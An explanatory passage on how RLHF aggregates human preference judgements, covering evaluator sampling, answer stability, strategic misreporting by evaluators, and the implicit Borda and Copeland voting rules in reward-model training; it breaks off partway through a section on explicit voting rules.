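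The choice of candidate responses can also introduce bias. Zhang and colleagues found that when models generated sets of four responses in the usual way, only about 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Instructing the models to write four responses representing diverse values raised this to 60%. If every candidate for the meat prompt is a version of response B, adding evaluators cannot reveal that many people would have preferred A.

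### Ways of selecting people

The calculations for unbiased pools assume a simple random draw, in which everyone in the target population is equally likely to take part. None of the pools above was drawn this way. Crowdworkers have chosen to join a platform, and if a developer did write to random members of the public, many wouldn't reply.

In a stratified draw, the developer divides the population into groups, such as age bands, and fills each group's share separately. This guards against a lopsided pool, but it improves precision less than people tend to expect. Suppose half the population is young and 70% of the young prefer A, against 34% of the old, which again makes 52% overall. Even with this wide gap, a stratified pool of 100 is only as precise as a random pool of about 115, because most of the disagreement is within the groups. Stratifying also corrects only for the traits it uses.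 If platform workers of every age like A less than other people their age do, matching on age does not remove that bias. A developer may also have reasons to depart from population shares. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects them.

Citizens' assemblies combine a lottery with stratification. Organisers typically invite many people at random, then draw a group that resembles the population from those who accept. The members hear evidence and discuss it, often over several days, before they decide. This suits questions such as whether a model should take a stance on eating meat, where a considered view may count for more than a first reaction. Because the members deliberate, the result no longer estimates what the public thinks now, and Kirk and colleagues point out that group deliberation may produce different outcomes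 from asking people one at a time. The members also influence one another, so 100 of them do not supply 100 independent opinions. Measuring how far the outcome depends on who took part would require comparing several assemblies, which is expensive.

Voters can also elect people to decide for them, or delegate the task to someone they trust. Unlike a sample of crowdworkers, these decision-makers have a mandate and can be replaced by the voters. However, elected bodies are not meant to match the makeup of the population, and their members usually differ from their voters in age, education and wealth. Voters also choose a candidate for several reasons at once, so someone elected for their views on privacy may have unrepresentative views on eating meat. Repeating the election with the same voters would probably return mostly the same people, so the result could be highly repeatable but still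 a poor guide to public opinion on any one prompt.

### Sampling questions as well as people

A preference dataset is a sample of questions as well as of people. In Qiu's model, which also covers legislatures and company boards, each item of data is a person-issue pair. The process draws an issue at random, with more important issues more likely to come up, then draws a person at random and records their preference on that issue. A mechanism has to use a finite set of these pairs to answer every issue, including those nobody was asked about. It does this by choosing from a fixed set of candidates, each a complete list of answers. For RLHF, the candidates are the different ways the language model could end up behaving.

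When every issue is a choice between two options, Qiu proves a generalisation bound. Let ε be the error the developer will tolerate and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The number of pairs has to be at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant and V, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the set of candidates is. It is the largest number of issues for which every possible combination of answers is given by some candidate. With that many pairs, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every candidate's share of matching judgements in the sample is within ε of its share in the whole population. The candidate that matches the sample best then has a population share within 2ε of the best candidate's. Halving ε takes at least four times as much data, and a more flexible model needs more data because it can fit chance patterns in the sample.

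The guarantee covers only average agreement over all issues, so a mechanism can meet it and still get the meat prompt wrong every time. It also doesn't ensure that two runs agree. If the population splits 51–49 on every issue, a candidate that always sides with the majority matches 51% of judgements and one that always sides with the minority matches 49%. The two candidates give opposite answers on every issue, but the bound treats them as only two points apart. Qiu doesn't give a value for c, so the formula shows how the data requirement grows but not how many pairs a developer needs. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't when 40 people give 1,000 labels each.

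With three or more options per issue, Qiu proves an impossibility result in the style of Arrow's theorem. It applies when every combination of rankings is available as a candidate. No mechanism that works from such samples can then satisfy all of these conditions, for every population, with a probability that approaches certainty as the sample grows:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the result does not put B above A.
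- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how people compare those two.
- Unless the population is evenly split between A and B, the mechanism settles on one order for them.

A stronger version covers restricted sets of candidates, which is closer to how a real language model behaves, since its answers to different prompts depend on one another. Suppose that whenever the set contains a candidate that ranks B above A, it also contains an otherwise identical candidate that ranks A above B, and that the same holds for putting B above C and C above A. One issue with such a loop is enough to make the conditions, adapted to restricted sets, incompatible.

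Asking more evaluators reduces sampling error but cannot remove a majority cycle that exists in the population. If the population shares the cycle of Ana, Ben and the later Chloe, then even with a million evaluators, any ranking of the three responses will go against a two-thirds majority on at least one pair.

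## Collecting judgements that hold up when asked again

The calculations so far treat each evaluator's answer as fixed, so the only randomness is in which evaluators are chosen. But Ana may pick response A today and response B next week. If many evaluators change their answers like this, neither a better pool nor a better aggregation rule will fix the problem.

As the example of the ten tired evaluators showed, a split vote can come from firm disagreement or from people making mistakes. If the votes are the same, every aggregation rule has to treat the two cases alike.

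Unstable answers can also produce the wrong winner. Suppose 100 people compare A with B, but only 40 have a view, and 30 of those prefer B. A is longer, and people without a view pick the longer response 70% of the time. A gets 42 votes from them and 10 from people who prefer it, so it wins by 52 to 48, even though three-quarters of those with a view prefer B. Another large pool would probably repeat the mistake. Asking the same people again would reveal the problem, because many of those without a view would change their answer.

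### Noise, ambiguity and real disagreement

When Ana and Ben choose different responses, one of them may have made a mistake, they may have understood the question differently, or they may want different things. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that the most likely explanation depends on the task. If two people count how often a name occurs in a document and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they are drawing on their own beliefs and experiences, and the disagreement is worth recording.

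*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds a case from survey research. People often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The table shows how a developer might tell the cases apart.

| Why Ana and Ben differ | What a check would show | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
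| One of them was careless or has no view | The answer changes when the same question comes back | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
| One of them formed a view on the spot | The answer changes with the wording or the order of the responses | Improve the question |
| They understood the question differently | Both repeat their answers, but explain "better" differently | Rewrite the instructions |
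| They want different things | Both repeat their answers and agree on what the question means | Keep both views and aggregate them |

Asking evaluators the same question twice can fail to reveal ambiguous wording, because each evaluator may apply their own meaning consistently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Interviews with a few evaluators may reveal the ambiguity, as may a statistical check on whether different groups respond differently to items that should measure the same thing.

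Tighter instructions reduce ambiguity, but they can also lead people to agree on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll recount how a research team classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to get its coders to agree. They succeeded, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### What happens when people answer twice

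Few preference datasets record the same person judging the same comparison twice. One exception comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

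| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 57% and 78%, even if the comparisons were independent, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. These people were also judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. Evaluators who judge strangers' prompts may well be less stable.

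A simple model shows what 68% would mean for a vote. Suppose each person has a usual answer and gives it with probability p. Two answers from the same person match if both are the usual one or neither is:

chance of repeating an answer = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 68% when p is 0.8. If 60% of the population usually prefers B, the share who choose B on a given day is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. B's lead shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the pool needed to keep the risk of a wrong majority at 5% grows from about 65 people to about 185.

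Under this model, two evaluators would agree only 68% of the time even if everyone had the same usual answer. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so that figure alone does not show they wanted different things. In a pool whose usual answers split 60–40, two people would agree only about 51% of the time. A developer can tell these cases apart by knowing how often people agree with themselves as well as with each other.

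Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two near-identical items, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of the 136, the prompt and response were identical, and the average gap was 35 points. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

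The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 conflicts to people having no real view, 14 to views formed on the spot, four to task errors and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion. They sorted the cases largely by content, reasoning that a greeting gives people little to have a view about, whereas a neutral answer about a celebrity can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Some of the scores may have differed because PRISM participants scored replies from several models together. A plain greeting may have received 100 beside worse replies and 10 beside better ones. The 44 cases cannot be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their conflicting scores.

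The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Seven pairs of similar prompts, rated by 100 people, gave 673 comparisons. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of them (36%). That figure overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs one prompt really was more harmful. On the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 71% of comparisons were within 15 points and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

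When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so the filter may partly select strict raters instead of careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. Conitzer and colleagues worry more generally that such corrections presuppose "true" values behind the answers, and that a developer could abuse them to remove inconvenient feedback. Choosing the filter before looking at the votes, and reporting which way the excluded people tended to vote, would make that abuse harder.

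### How much latitude evaluators have

Evaluators may also give stable answers by standards that nobody wrote down. To measure this latitude, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech, and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two responses each principle favoured. They applied this to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset, and distinguished three situations:

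- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** two principles favour different responses, so the evaluator has to decide which matters more.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response, so the evaluator can choose for any reason.

Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. On the meat prompt, for example, a principle against cruelty might favour response A and one about respecting personal choices might favour C. In Anthropic's data, no principle prevailed in every conflict, but evaluators most often sided with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least often with those on helpfulness, obedience and free speech. This is roughly what one would expect from people told to look for harm.

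When the principles agreed on which response was better, evaluators chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF the rate was 14.4% for overall preference, 14.0% when people judged only safety and 20.0% when they judged only helpfulness.

The evidence doesn't establish that these choices are arbitrary, although Buyl and colleagues call them that. The 21 principles did not guide the original evaluators, who may have had good reasons that the list omits. The consensus is also only GPT-4o's reading of the principles. In Anthropic's data, GPT-4o's own preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the human disagreement with the consensus may therefore reflect a different reading of the same principles. Because the analysis treats all the human evaluators as one, it can't show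 whether individuals were inconsistent or different people had different priorities.

To make these priorities explicit, Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking each evaluator to justify a ranking by stating how well each response satisfies each principle on a fixed list. The developer could then learn separately how responses score on each principle and how much weight each principle should get. Each judgement would take longer, and someone would still have to choose the list.

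### Answers meant to steer the result

Repeat questions do not catch deliberate misreporting, because a determined liar gives the same false answer each time. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the incentive to lie with three evaluators who think a response deserves 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If all three report honestly, the mean is 5. The first evaluator wants the result as close to 3 as possible, so they report 0, which lowers the mean to 4. If the developer uses the median, the first evaluator gains nothing by lying, because the result is 6 either way.

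In this setting the median is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can do better by misreporting. Exaggerating doesn't help because the median doesn't depend on how far an outlying rating is from the rest. For the same reason, the median is still 6 even if the first evaluator sincerely thinks the response deserves 0.

The protection also fails when ratings decide which of several responses wins. Suppose Ana honestly rates A at 9 and B at 8, while two other evaluators rate A at 5 and 7, and B at 6 and 9. The medians are 7 for A and 8 for B, so B wins. If Ana instead rates B at 0, its median falls to 6 and A, her favourite, wins.

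The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, implies that changing the voting rule cannot remove this problem in general. It covers rules that always pick a single winner, allow at least three responses to win and accept any ranking from each evaluator. Under every such rule, either one fixed evaluator always decides the winner, or an evaluator can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The theorem doesn't show how often such opportunities arise, or whether an evaluator would recognise one.

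A paid worker who judges a few prompts without seeing anyone else's answers has little ability or reason to manipulate the result. Conitzer and colleagues accept that not knowing how others will answer can weaken the incentive to manipulate, but warn that developers often can't guarantee that evaluators lack this information. The risk of manipulation is probably greater when a developer promises to follow a public panel's decision on a contested question, because campaigners then have a reason to join and coordinate.

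Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage manipulation can do and what must be given up to prevent it. In their model, each evaluator scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, and the aim is to maximise the average benefit to all evaluators. They show that in the worst case a single strategic evaluator can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, this evaluator disagrees with the rest and exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

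With k evaluators, any method that makes honesty everyone's best policy achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or 2.5% for 40 evaluators. This is because such a method has to follow one evaluator or choose between two fixed options, a result that goes back to Gibbard and Satterthwaite, and either can suit the group very badly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each evaluator's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights still compatible with the data. With n comparisons per evaluator and d features, the guarantees have roughly this form, leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours:

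gain from misreporting ≤ √(d/n)

loss of average benefit ≤ √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

If each person makes four times as many comparisons, the amount an evaluator can gain by lying is halved. Doubling the number of evaluators shrinks the first part of the loss but doubles the second. Preventing that increase requires four times as many comparisons per person, or eight times as many in total. The guarantees also assume that the model can combine features freely within fixed limits, but a real response can't be both as brief and as thorough as possible.

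### What to ask, and what each choice reveals

Richer questions can reveal differences that no number of single comparisons would. Suppose each person makes two comparisons about eating meat:

1. A formal argument that it is wrong, against a casual argument that it isn't.
2. A casual argument that it is wrong, against a formal argument that it isn't.

The table shows the answers from three imaginary populations.

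| Population | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | People who pick the same verdict both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the verdict, evenly split | 50–50 | 50–50 | 100% |
| Cares only about tone, evenly split | 50–50 | 50–50 | 0% |
| Has no preference and picks at random | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50% |

The three populations look identical if each person answers only one of the questions, but two answers from each person separate them completely. The difference matters to the developer, who might look for a balanced response for the first population and let users set the tone for the second.

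Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a general version of this. They represent each person by a set of weights on the features of a response. One comparison per person is enough to find the average weights, and so the response with the highest average benefit, but not to find how widely people differ. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. A single graded question, which asks whether someone prefers one response to another by more than a set amount, is also enough for almost any choice of that amount.

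These results concern what is possible with enough people, and estimating finer details of the distribution takes more of them. Ge and colleagues also assume that everyone has the same overall strength of feeling and that the developer can construct a pair of responses that differs in any chosen combination of features. Halpern and colleagues describe other work in which people pick the best of three responses, which can identify even more under suitable assumptions. They also point to response times, which can indicate how strongly someone prefers an answer and which an annotation platform can record without asking anything extra.

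Two answers from one person are useful only if the developer can link them. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically drop evaluator identifiers. A random code for each person would be enough for most of the checks described here, without publishing names. The main choices compare as follows.

| Choice | What it reveals | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some questions days later | How often people give the same answer | Ambiguity or deliberate misreporting |
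| Give each item to several evaluators | Whether people split on that item | Why they split |
| Ask how strong a preference is | Which choices may be more stable | Whether "much better" means the same to everyone |
| Keep a code for each evaluator | Whose answers belong together | Anything about people who answer only once |
| Ask each person two different comparisons | Which preferences go together | Whether either answer would be the same next week |

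Some of these take little effort. Repeating 100 questions in a batch of 1,000 judgements would show how often people agree with themselves, to within about nine percentage points. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot, a practice round and short tasks, all of which reduce noise before the main collection starts. They also advise against reporting raw percentage agreement, because two people who guess between two responses agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for two evaluators, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, a raw rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46.

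Strength of preference needs more care than the other choices, partly because strategic evaluators can exaggerate it. After finding that slight preferences were less stable, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" judgements to train and test its reward model, which left 291 of 673 clear preferences. That removes some noise, but on a contested question it could also remove most of one side's judgements. If many people slightly prefer the balanced response to the meat prompt and a few strongly prefer A or C, keeping only strong preferences would leave hardly any judgements in favour of the balanced response.

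## The voting rule hidden in standard reward training

After collecting evaluators' judgements, developers usually fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to them. This implicitly chooses a voting rule, because in an idealised setting the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

To define the Borda score here, take one prompt and a source of candidate responses, usually the language model itself. Let D(z) be the share of sampled responses that are z, and let P(y, z) be the share of the population that prefers y to z. Then

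Borda(y) = sum over all z of D(z) × P(y, z)

This is how often people would prefer y to a response drawn at random, counting a comparison of y with itself as half a win. If every response is equally common, it ranks responses in the same order as the points version of the Borda count.

### Why the scores follow the Borda order

The idealised developer has unlimited comparisons, draws both responses in each pair independently from the same source, and can give each response any score at all. Halpern and colleagues prove the result for this setting in four steps:

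1. Write down the loss. The pair y and z contributes −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y)), weighted by how often the pair comes up, which is proportional to D(y) × D(z).
2. Find the slope. As r(y) rises, this pair's loss changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted share of people who prefer y minus the actual share.
3. Set the total slope to zero, as it must be at the minimum. The factor D(y) cancels, which leaves: sum over z of D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y). So for every response, the average win rate that the model predicts equals the actual one.
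4. Compare responses. Let f(t) be the sum over z of D(z) × σ(t − r(z)). Step 3 then reads Borda(y) = f(r(y)), with the same f for every response. Since f always rises with t, one response has a higher score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

These steps don't require people to choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, so the result holds even when they don't, for instance when their majority preferences form a cycle.

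Step 4 relies on every response facing the same mix of opponents. Otherwise, a response that wins half its comparisons against strong opponents scores higher than one that wins half against weak ones, as in chess ratings, and the order can differ from Borda's. The proof also requires the loss to reach its minimum at finite scores. If everyone prefers y to everything else, raising r(y) always lowers the loss, so the best score is infinite. A small penalty on squared scores fixes this and preserves the order when sampling is equal. When sampling is unequal, each score's penalty must also be weighted by D(y). Finally, a real reward model can't set each score freely, which can also break the result.

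The same argument covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The proof shows that responses with higher Borda scores get larger increases in probability. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, goes further and describes the increases as proportional to the scores, which the proof doesn't establish. In the idealised setting, the link to Borda holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified, although the chapter warns that it fails in that case.

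### From chess ratings to hidden context

Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 3 in a 1929 paper on rating chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and several others did later. Halpern and colleagues report that all of them assumed the Bradley-Terry model was correct, and credit Anderson and colleagues with the version closest to the one above.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF. The paper studies hidden context, which is anything that affects an evaluator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the evaluator's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, and which of two sets of instructions the evaluator was following. A single score per response has to average over hidden context in some way, and the theorem identifies that average as the Borda count.

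That average doesn't reflect how much people care. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit when the assistant mentions the grants and 20% gain twenty points. Mentioning the grants raises the average benefit by 3.2 points per user, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving them out, so the assistant learns not to mention them.

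A better fitting method can't fix this in general. If the low-income students gained only one point each, the average would be −0.6, but the comparisons would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that sees only such comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit. They also show that the fitted order does match average benefit, under mild conditions, if people differ from the average only through independent noise that has the same distribution for every response. This assumption fits evaluators who make random mistakes because they are tired better than evaluators who disagree about which response is better.

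Their experiment used Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which evaluators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A single reward model trained on both halves isn't told which criterion the evaluators were instructed to use, so the criterion is hidden context. The researchers then had reward models score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help.

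| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with evaluators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

As a remedy, they trained models that output a range of possible scores for each response, where a wide range suggests hidden context. Ranking responses by the bottom end of that range (its first percentile) cut the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. The experiment shows that mixing two standards in one score has a downside, but it isn't evidence against Borda in particular, since other ways of averaging the two standards might have done no better.

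### Five evaluators, three responses

In the meat prompt, response A argues against eating meat, B is balanced and C defends it. Three evaluators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority ranks A first, and A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner.

With equal sampling, however, B has the highest Borda score. It wins 7 of its 10 one-to-one votes against the other responses, while A wins 6 and C wins 2. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same five rankings, with colours in place of responses, and finds the outcome counterintuitive.

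| Pair | Evaluators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model ranks the first pair in the wrong order. It matches each response's average win rate, as the proof requires, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score above A's. The last training step then widens the gap. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B and β is 0.1, the trained model gives B about 21 times as often as A.

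B's lead depends on how often C turns up among the sampled responses. Against an opponent that is A or B, A does better than B by a tenth (0.5 to 0.4, or 0.6 to 0.5). Against C, B does better by four-tenths (1 to 0.6). If c is C's share of the samples, then

Borda(B) − Borda(A) = 0.4c − 0.1(1 − c) = 0.5c − 0.1

This is positive only when c is more than a fifth.

| Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Winner |
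|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | A |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 | Tie |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.567 | 0.633 | B |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.570 | 0.670 | B |

The evaluators' preferences are the same in all these rows. All five prefer B to C, so C is never a serious candidate, yet how often it appears determines which of the other two wins. That frequency depends on the starting model, the sampling settings and any filter the developer applies, and reworded copies of C would raise it too. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this dependence on the sampled comparisons as a key limitation of RLHF. Stanford adds a practical cause: annotation pipelines may pick out longer or more controversial responses.

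This affects any test that repeats the process. Runs that begin with the same starting model share its tendencies, so they could keep producing B even with a fresh pool of evaluators each time. A developer who changed the starting model and kept the same five evaluators might get A.

### What Borda favours

Borda favors responses that are broadly acceptable. In the example, everyone ranks B first or second, while two people in five rank A last. That is a reasonable argument for B when an assistant gives one answer to millions of people. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Borda also never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it, provided the reward model can give each response any score.

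Borda count can overrule a majority, but it can't rank a Condorcet winner last. A Condorcet winner beats every opponent more than half the time, so its Borda score is above 0.5, while the average score across sampled responses is always 0.5. By the same reasoning, a response that loses every majority vote can't come first.

Critics object that Borda favours bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the loss function, not only because of deliberate safety training. Halpern and colleagues also describe Borda as favouring a compromise over a polarising response. That is often true, but a response needs more than being everybody's second choice to win. Suppose half the population ranks A, B, C and the other half ranks C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly and all three responses tie at 0.5, although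 B is the obvious compromise. With equal sampling, B can score higher than both A and C only if some people rank it first. So blandness in a deployed model may owe more to written instructions than to the voting rule.

Borda is also vulnerable to strategic voting, because evaluators can help their favourite by ranking its closest rival last. If two of A's three supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls from 7 wins to 5 and A wins with 6. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that other voting rules can be manipulated too, but this strategy is easy to find.

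Whether A or B is the better winner depends on how strongly the evaluators hold their preferences, which the rankings don't record. If A's supporters strongly prefer it and the other two evaluators are nearly indifferent, A has both the majority and the higher average benefit, but Borda still picks B. The effect of C's frequency is harder to defend, because nobody offers it as a reason for preferring either answer.

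### Voting on each pair first

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. The proof still applies, with P(y, z) now equal to 1 if the majority prefers y and 0 if it prefers z. With equal sampling, a response's rank then depends on how many opponents it beats in majority votes, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two opponents, B beats one and C beats none, so the order becomes A, B, C.

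Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this Copeland RLHF and prove that it ranks a Condorcet winner first if one exists. With such labels, raising the Condorcet winner's score always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best fit, but the small penalty on large scores solves that here too.

Majority labels also remove most of the effect of sampling. If the majorities contain no cycle, a response beats every response ranked below it and everything those responses beat, so it scores higher than they do however often each opponent is sampled. A would still win whether C made up 5% or 50% of the samples. If the majorities form a cycle, each response beats one of the others, and the order again depends on how often each is sampled.

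In exchange, the developer loses all information about margins, since a vote of three to two counts the same as five to zero. Close votes also matter more. If a new pool preferred B to A by three to two, the label for that pair would flip from 1 to 0, and B would go from one win to two. Under Borda with equal sampling, the same change would only widen B's existing lead. In other examples Borda is more fragile, so neither rule is always more repeatable.

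### When each pair has one label

RLHF can ignore majorities, yet it works well in practice. Xiao and colleagues attribute its success to developers usually paying for only one judgement per pair. With a single label, P is always 0 or 1, as it is after a majority vote, so the Borda and Copeland rules give the same ranking. Ordinary RLHF then ranks the Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one. Its whole ranking agrees with the labels unless they form a cycle, in which case no ranking can agree with all of them.

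The theorem formally requires that exactly one evaluator judge each pair of responses to the prompt. Different evaluators may judge different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) restates the condition as one label for each comparison, which omits the requirement that every pair have a label. For example, the theorem doesn't cover a prompt with six responses if only five of the fifteen pairs are labeled.

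Xiao and colleagues write that real alignment work often meets the condition. They argue that a second label per pair would double the cost of labeling, and they cite InstructGPT's procedure, but they don't count how many datasets qualify. The known details of particular datasets only partly support their claim. For InstructGPT, usually one contractor ranked each whole set of responses, which gives a comparison for every pair in the set. Datasets with two responses per prompt and one label also qualify, but for them the theorem guarantees only that the chosen response gets the higher score. The Community Alignment prompts that ten or more people judged do not qualify.

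The bigger difficulty is that when only one person votes on a pair, the "majority" is just that person's preference. Suppose the developer independently picks one of the five evaluators at random to label each pair in the example. Everyone prefers B to C, so only the labels for the other two pairs can vary.

| Label for A against B | Label for A against C | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 36% | A first |
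| B | A | 24% | B first |
| B | C | 16% | B first |
| A | C | 24% | Three-way tie |

Every row is consistent with the theorem. Yet A comes first in only 36% of runs, even though it wins every majority vote among the five evaluators, while B comes first in 40%. Two runs reach the same result (A first, B first or a tie) only about 35% of the time. If one randomly chosen evaluator judges all three pairs, as in InstructGPT, the reward model reproduces that person's ranking. A then wins 60% of the time, and two runs agree 52% of the time. A reward model that follows the majority in its data is not guaranteed to follow the majority of the pool, let alone of the target population.

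These calculations treat the prompt in isolation, but a real reward model learns from many prompts at once. Suppose the dataset contains a thousand questions like the one about meat, with similar responses and one label per pair. About 600 labels will favour the A-like response over the B-like one, and about 400 will favour the B-like one. A model that treats these questions alike can't match every label, so it fits the 60–40 split, and with equal sampling the B-like responses again rank first. A model would behave as the theorem describes only if it memorised each prompt's labels, which developers usually try to prevent by training for a single pass. Single-label RLHF is therefore probably closer to Borda than to Copeland on contested questions that recur in many forms.

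A developer who wants majorities to decide such questions has to collect several judgements of the same pair. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this requires many more evaluators and much more data. A reliable majority on a 60–40 question takes about 65 judgements, which would cost at least $65 per pair at a dollar or more each.

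## Choosing an explicit voting rule

Ordinary reward training tends towards the Borda order, and a majority vote on each pair gives the Copeland rule. A developer who wants a different rule, or wants to defend one of these openly, has to decide which rule to use and where in the process to apply it.

### Where a rule can act

Conitzer and colleagues describe several points at which a voting rule could be applied. The earliest is before the reward model is trained. A jury, instead of a single evaluator, ranks the responses to each prompt, the voting rule combines the jurors' rankings into one, and the reward model learns from that collective ranking. Any rule that works on rankings can be used, and an outsider with the ballots can check the count. The main drawback is the number of rankings needed. With a jury of 23 for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts, evaluators would have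 had to produce 759,000. The collective ranking also omits the margins by which jurors preferred one response to another, as does a majority vote on each pair.

A developer can also model individual preferences before combining them. The developer trains a model to predict how a person with given features, such as age or country, would rate a response. The developer then generates a large set of feature profiles that matches the target population, predicts a rating for each profile, and combines the ratings into the score that reinforcement learning uses. The ratings can be combined by, for example, averaging or multiplying them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the product favours the response that everyone likes moderately. A developer can switch between such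 formulas without collecting new judgements, and can correct for a pool that doesn't match the population. But the ratings are only predictions. If people of the same age and country disagree with each other about eating meat, profiles built from age and country will miss most of the disagreement.

The developer can use the same predictions to simulate votes. One option is to hold a vote for each training prompt and train the language model to imitate the winning response. Another is to hold a vote whenever a user sends a prompt. The system generates many candidate responses, predicts how a representative set of people would rate each, and returns the winner. With 16 candidates and 100 simulated people, it must predict 1,600 ratings before the user sees a reply. But this option needs no further training of the language model, so no later optimisation step can magnify a narrow win.

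An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, put the rule in the training loss instead. One of their losses imitates Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts as few of the evaluators' pairwise preferences as possible:

loss = σ(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / τ)

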